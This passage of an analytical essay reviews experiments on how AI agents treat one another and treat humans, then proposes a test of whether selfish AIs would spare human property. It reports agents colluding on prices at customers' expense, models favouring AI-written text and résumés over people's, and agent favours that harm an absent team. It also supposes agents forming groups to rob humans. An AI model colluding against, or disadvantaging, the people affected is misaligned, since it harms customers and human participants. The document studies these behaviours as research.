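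The financiers of Indian removal are probably the closest human parallel to selfish AIs. They relied on firm rules about shares, bonds and debts, and Saunt found it striking that they never commented on the morality of what they were funding. They insured cotton grown by enslaved people and, in his words, "just as happily speculated in native dispossession".

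## How do present AI agents treat one another, and how do they treat humans?

Researchers can run the same situation twice with AI agents and change only whom the agents are dealing with, which is impossible with the financiers of the 1830s and their victims. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 64 agents built on GPT-4o mini, each playing a student at the same school.

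In one condition, the researchers divided the agents at random into two equal groups. Each agent chose how to divide points between two students, knowing only which group each student belonged to. The agent received no points, and the students never learned who had made the choice. In one version, the options ranged from 18 points for the first student and 6 for the second to almost the reverse, with 12 each in the middle. Agents stayed close to the middle when both students belonged to the same group. When only one belonged to the agent's own group, that student got about 15 points on average and the outsider about 9. The bias was stronger in a version where the outsider lost only half as much as the insider gained.

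In the other condition, all 64 agents formed one group, and the researchers told them that everyone in the other group was human. The bias disappeared, and the outsider also got about 12 points. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a norm of consideration for humans that the model has learned. They also found that the bias can return when agents doubt that the others are human.

The humans were only labels, so no real person gained or lost anything. But the result goes against Grace's fear of an obvious boundary between humans and AIs. Here the boundary protected humans, because the agents favoured their own side over other AIs but not over people. A self-interested agent, however, would have no such consideration for people.

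### When generosity costs something

Wang's agents gave up nothing by being fair, so their choices are a poor guide to how they would act with something at stake. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested how much such stakes matter with fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models. Chen placed the agents in about 4,400 small societies, most with eight members in two arbitrarily named groups. The agents shared points for ten rounds and then made a series of separate decisions.

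When agents could only divide ten points between an insider and an outsider, they often strongly favoured the insider on the basis of a group name alone. The name mattered much less once they could keep points for themselves. Among the twelve models with a clear bias, the median gap between the insider's and outsider's points fell from about 6 to about 2.

The agents' behaviour depended more on what they had seen others do. Chen gave some of them invented records of earlier rounds. When the record showed everyone sharing equally, hardly any favouritism remained. When it showed the agent's own group favouring the other group, all fifteen OpenAI models favoured the other group too. Without a record, GPT-6 Astra divided its points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, but when the record showed each group favouring itself, it gave members of its own group 5.6 points more than members of the other. Claude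 Opus 5.5, by contrast, copied generosity towards the other group but mostly did not copy favouritism towards its own.

This somewhat supports Assadi's hope that AIs will keep the property system they inherit, since most of these models continued whatever pattern they found. They would presumably have continued a pattern of robbing humans just as readily. Chen's societies contained no humans, though. Copying a pattern also differs from judging that it serves one's interests, so an agent that copies may keep to a rule that a selfish agent would abandon.

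The agents' willingness to punish also depended on how the rest of their group reacted. When a member of their own group cheated, nearly all agents on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models gave up a point to disown the cheater publicly. When the rest of the group excused the cheating, the share that gave up the point fell to 44 per cent on GPT-4.1, 42 per cent on GPT-4o and 8 per cent on o3. Agents like these would probably not punish an AI for robbing a human if the other AIs in their society excused the robbery.

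### A taste for what AIs write

An agent can disadvantage humans without a view about who deserves what. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, asked five language models to choose between two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a model. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The table shows how often the models and a small group of human judges chose the version written by GPT-4.

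| Item | Models | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

The comparison with people is rough because there were only 13 human judges in all. For descriptions by the older GPT-3.5, the gap was smaller for products and papers and disappeared for films. But if AI buyers have the same bias, people who write their own advertisements will lose business to sellers who use a model. Laurito and colleagues call the price of access to a good model a "gate tax" on human sellers. The bias would also weaken the protection humans get from trade.

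It is less clear whether models favour all AI-written text or only text from their own lineage. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed 21,828 of these choices and found no detectable preference for a model's own writing. The estimate was 1.9 percentage points, with a margin of error that included zero. By comparison, models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 41 to 59 points more often than people did. In this setting, the models behaved as if all AI prose belonged to one group, which is closer to the division between AIs and humans that Yudkowsky and Soares expect than to rivalry between lineages.

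In contrast, a study of job applications found that models preferred résumés they had written themselves to those written by people or by other models, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025). Self-preference over human-written résumés ranged from 68 to 88 per cent. Like a general preference for AI writing, this bias disadvantages people who write their own résumés, but it also disadvantages applicants who used a different model from the one evaluating them.

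Models also give other AIs' opinions a little more weight than humans'. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, had 12 models answer questions after seeing seven other participants agree on a wrong answer. The models adopted that answer 13.3 per cent of the time when the participants were unlabelled, 17.4 per cent when they were labelled as AIs, and 11.8 per cent when they were labelled as humans. The rate for humans was not reliably different from the unlabelled rate. The rate fell to 4.2 per cent when the participants belonged to an arbitrary rival group, such as Green instead of Blue.

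The models trusted AIs slightly more but did not dismiss humans as outsiders. Soffer and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained the models to defer to people, or that the models may have assumed the unlabelled participants were human. Asking the models to reason before they answered removed most of the difference between groups. The effect on judgement was small, and no human lost anything because of the answers.

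### Cooperation with nobody outside it

Whether present agents can keep a rule among themselves depends heavily on the model. In 2024, Giorgio Piatti and colleagues had groups of agents share simulated resources, such as a lake whose fish would die out if the agents caught too many. Only the most capable models kept the resource going, and even the best did so in fewer than 54 per cent of runs.

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) gave each agent 20 tokens that it could contribute to its group. With no manager and no communication, the cooperation rate was 100 per cent for agents built on Claude, 99.7 per cent for GPT-4o, 96 per cent for Gemini, 64 per cent for DeepSeek, 16 per cent for Grok and zero for Qwen. If incentives alone explained these rates, models playing the same game should have behaved much more alike.

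Greater ability doesn't ensure cooperation either. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested eight models in a game where agents needed information from one another and could send it for free. Some withheld it even though the researchers told them to maximise the group's success. Withholding information gained an agent nothing, so a selfish agent would have had no reason to do it.

Agents can also settle on an arrangement without anyone choosing it for them. In an experiment that Ariel Flint Ashery and colleagues published in 2025, pairs of agents earned a reward if they picked the same name for something. Whole populations came to use a single name, although each agent dealt with only one other at a time. Populations could also develop a strong preference for one name even when individual agents had none. The agents formed a focal point, as Assadi's argument requires, but the names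 were equally good for everyone, whereas a rule that spares humans and one that doesn't would have different payoffs for the AIs choosing between them.

None of these experiments includes anyone the agents could harm by cooperating. The fish were a resource, and every agent had an interest in keeping them alive.

### Customers as the third party

When two sellers collude to keep prices high, they cooperate with each other at the expense of their customers, who are outsiders to the arrangement. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Fish and colleagues which, like several later studies, found that language models could produce such prices without anyone designing them to collude. Agents can also divide markets between them. *Institutional AI* (2026) reports that profit-seeking agents with a lasting memory came to specialise in different goods,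 even without communicating directly.

AI agents that set prices don't always overcharge customers. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a market in which the cheapest seller gets all the business, which should push prices down almost to cost. Agents that set a new price every round after seeing their rivals' past prices could keep prices well above that level. Other agents received summaries of their own results and periodically set the odds of charging various prices. When these agents played against each other, they moved towards competitive prices. The difference came from how the researchers had connected the models to the market, not from consideration for customers.

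Sellers can charge high prices without having an agreement they would defend. A seller may misjudge the market, or follow a fixed rule that ignores its rival. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, therefore tested whether agents punish a partner that cuts its price. They copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for a single round, and compared the other seller's response with what it did in the original. If both sellers had charged 1.81 and one was forced down to 1.63, a seller that matched the cut would charge 1.63 in the next round of the copy but still 1.81 in the original.

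Tran and Yu applied this test to small language models they had trained by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely the more reward it earns. The only reward was the agent's own profit, so these models are closer to self-interested agents than any in the experiments above.

The agents' behavior depended on whom they trained against. Against copies of itself, the smallest model learned a fixed markup that kept prices near the competitive level, and it ignored its rival. Against a rival that copied its last price, it learned to keep prices high but never to punish price cuts. Against a rival that kept undercutting it, it learned to match the cuts. When Tran and Yu paired such agents with copies of themselves, those trained against the price-copying rival and those trained against the undercutting rival earned the same high profits. Only the agents trained against the undercutting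 rival punished price cuts, and they did so in only four of nine training runs. Small cuts were still profitable.

As game theory predicts, prices depended on the discount factor. In a version of the training against the cheat, the agent got credit only for the current round's profit, and its prices ended up close to the competitive level. Agents that also got credit for later profits, at a discount factor of 0.9, learned to keep prices near the level a monopolist would choose.

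More surprisingly, agents can fail to learn a punishment that would benefit them. A long price war would have deterred the cheat and left the punishing agent better off, but the agents rarely tried one, so training didn't reinforce it. Simpler learning programs that tried every price did learn to use price wars, but slowly. When Tran and Yu forced price wars during the language models' training, the models learned to use them, but in three of four runs they did so mostly in situations like those where the price wars had been forced.

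This should lower confidence that selfish AIs will enforce rules well, including rules that benefit them. Punishing someone for harming a human would be even harder to learn by accident, because it doesn't benefit the punisher until other agents support it. But much more capable agents could work out that a punishment would benefit them before they tried it. Of the nine language models that Tran and Yu merely instructed to maximise profit in the pricing game, only GPT-5.2 responded in ways that counted as punishment.

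Customers also differ from the powerless humans in the earlier examples because they can refuse to buy, so sellers need at least some of them to keep buying. And the agents in the pricing experiments had no opportunity to consider a rule about customers, such as a ban on overcharging that the sellers enforced against each other. The experiments show that agents can cooperate at outsiders' expense, which the folk theorem already allowed, but not how often agents would choose to do this if they could choose an arrangement that protected outsiders instead.

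Agents can also harm outsiders without being selfish. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) found that 43.7 per cent of the favours agents did one another on specially designed software tasks harmed an absent team. A harmless alternative always existed, but by default the agents did not know about the harm.

### Three explanations for treating a human well

An agent might treat a human well because its developers trained it to be considerate, because it imitates norms it found in human writing, or because other agents would punish it for behaving badly. The behaviour could look the same in each case, but only the last explanation would apply to an agent that did not care about humans.

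*Social Priors* (2026) gives direct evidence that training affects how models treat people. It compared models after training that encouraged either prosocial or antisocial behaviour. In a trust game, a player decides how much money to send to someone who may later return some of it. The model OLMo sent an unfamiliar person $2.30 before this training, $3.40 after the prosocial version and $1.10 after the antisocial one. In another test, the other player had reciprocated ten times. Antisocial models sent $7.30 to an ordinary person but only $3.70 to someone described as a user of AI assistants, while prosocial models sent about $8.60 to both. Both recipients had the same record, so incentives can't explain why the antisocial models sent them different amounts.

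Developers' instructions can change agents' behaviour without new training. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) found that agents dividing a sum of money often preferred a fair split, but that the instructions in their system prompt significantly affected their choices. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) says models are usually willing to cooperate because they were trained on carefully selected data, and warns that competition may change this.

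Imitation could work for humans or against them, because people write a great deal about fairness and the value of human life, but also about the faults of outsiders. *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2024) tested how 77 models completed sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models, which are trained to continue text but not in how to behave, favoured their own group and disparaged others. Only some of the models with later training did. An AI that learned about groups from people might therefore treat humans as members of its own group or as outsiders, depending on which group it identified with.

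Incentives are the hardest of the three to find in these experiments. They can't explain why Wang's agents were fair to humans, because the agents had nothing to gain and the recipients couldn't identify them. Chen's agents could keep points, but they made their final decisions separately, with no later round in which anyone could punish them. In most of the other studies, researchers told a model to seek profit or just let it play. An instruction to be selfish doesn't remove what the model has learned about how to treat people.

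We can still learn from present systems whether selfish agents could learn a given kind of cooperation at all, how much it depends on what agents observe, and whether agents that benefit from a rule will accept the losses involved in enforcing it. But as long as present systems have consideration for humans built in, we can't learn from them how selfish AIs would treat humans. Bad behaviour by present agents isn't good evidence of this either, because an agent may harm someone through a misunderstanding or by copying human prejudice, when a shrewd selfish agent would have seen that the harm wasn't in its interest.

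### A direct test

A better experiment would reward agents only for their own returns, let them enforce rules against one another, and include humans who had no power over the agents. Tran and Yu's training method would be a good starting point, preferably with base models to limit the effect of earlier training in considerate behaviour. The earlier figures would make the predictions easy to check.

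Suppose there are ten agents. In each round, each agent can gain 10 in total by trading with the other nine. Each agent can also take goods worth 4 from the account of a human participant, who can't resist or offer anything in return and who keeps whatever is left. Every agent can see who took what, and can refuse to trade with any other agent for any reason.

The researchers can set the discount factor by choosing the chance that the game continues after each round. At 0.9, as in the earlier example, leaving the human alone is worth 100 and taking from the human is worth only 50. At 0.3, leaving the human alone is worth about 14.3 and taking is worth about 15.7, even if every other agent punishes it. Agents that spare humans only for fear of punishment should stop at 0.3. They should also stop if the researchers hide who took what. If they still spare humans under these conditions, training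 or imitation is the more likely explanation.

To find out whether any agents enforce the rule, the researchers could copy the running game and force one agent in the copy to rob its human. If the others then traded less with that agent than they did in the original game, they would be treating the robbery of humans as an offence. In a second copy, the researchers could force the same agent to rob another agent instead, to show how much more seriously the others took that.

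The experiment also needs a version in which the powerless party is an AI. If agents punished the robbery of a helpless AI but not of a helpless human, the rule would protect AIs and exclude humans, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. If they punished neither, the rule would depend on power, as with Hume's weaker creatures. If they punished both, the result would best support Hanson, since the agents would be applying one law to everyone who owned something.

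Testing Assadi's argument would require changing this game, because nobody in it has a reason to fear being robbed next. The researchers could let agents save their earnings, let others seize those savings, and make some agents unable to trade halfway through. If agents that expected to lose the ability to trade saved less after seeing a human robbed, or refused to deal with the robber, that would be evidence of the fear he describes. How often robbery then spread from humans to agents would give a first estimate of q, the chance that robbers turn on one another.

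The game should also let agents change the rule together. With these payoffs, a group of seven of the ten agents would gain by robbing humans and trading only among themselves, since each would expect 110 instead of 100. A group of six would only break even. The researchers could run the game with and without private messages and see whether groups of seven formed. They could also use Chen's method and start some games with a record of respect for human property and others with a record of robbery. If each pattern lasted, inheritance would matter as much as Assadi hopes. If both kinds of game ended in robbery, the inherited rule would have been too weak to prevent it.

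Studies of how AI agents treat humans should record how much the humans keep, not only whether they have anything left. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) reports a game in which three players divided 12 points and any two could agree to leave out the third. All 2,234 participants were human, but some appeared to the others as AIs. In mixed groups, those players earned about 18 per cent less. Most of the gap came from worse terms in agreements that included them, and less than a third from exclusion. Humans among AIs could likewise be included in every agreement and still lose most of their property.

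The main difficulty would be training the agents without building in the result. If they rarely try to punish, they won't learn to, and the absence of a protective rule would show only that they hadn't discovered one. Researchers would have to force some punishments into the training, as Tran and Yu did with price wars. To avoid biasing the result, they would need as many examples of agents punishing others for robbing humans as for sparing them.

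They would also need many runs. Tran and Yu's agents learned to punish in four of nine runs, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 14 to 79 per cent. A hundred runs would reduce the margin of error to about 10 percentage points either way, enough to distinguish a rule that selfish agents usually reach from one they reach only occasionally.
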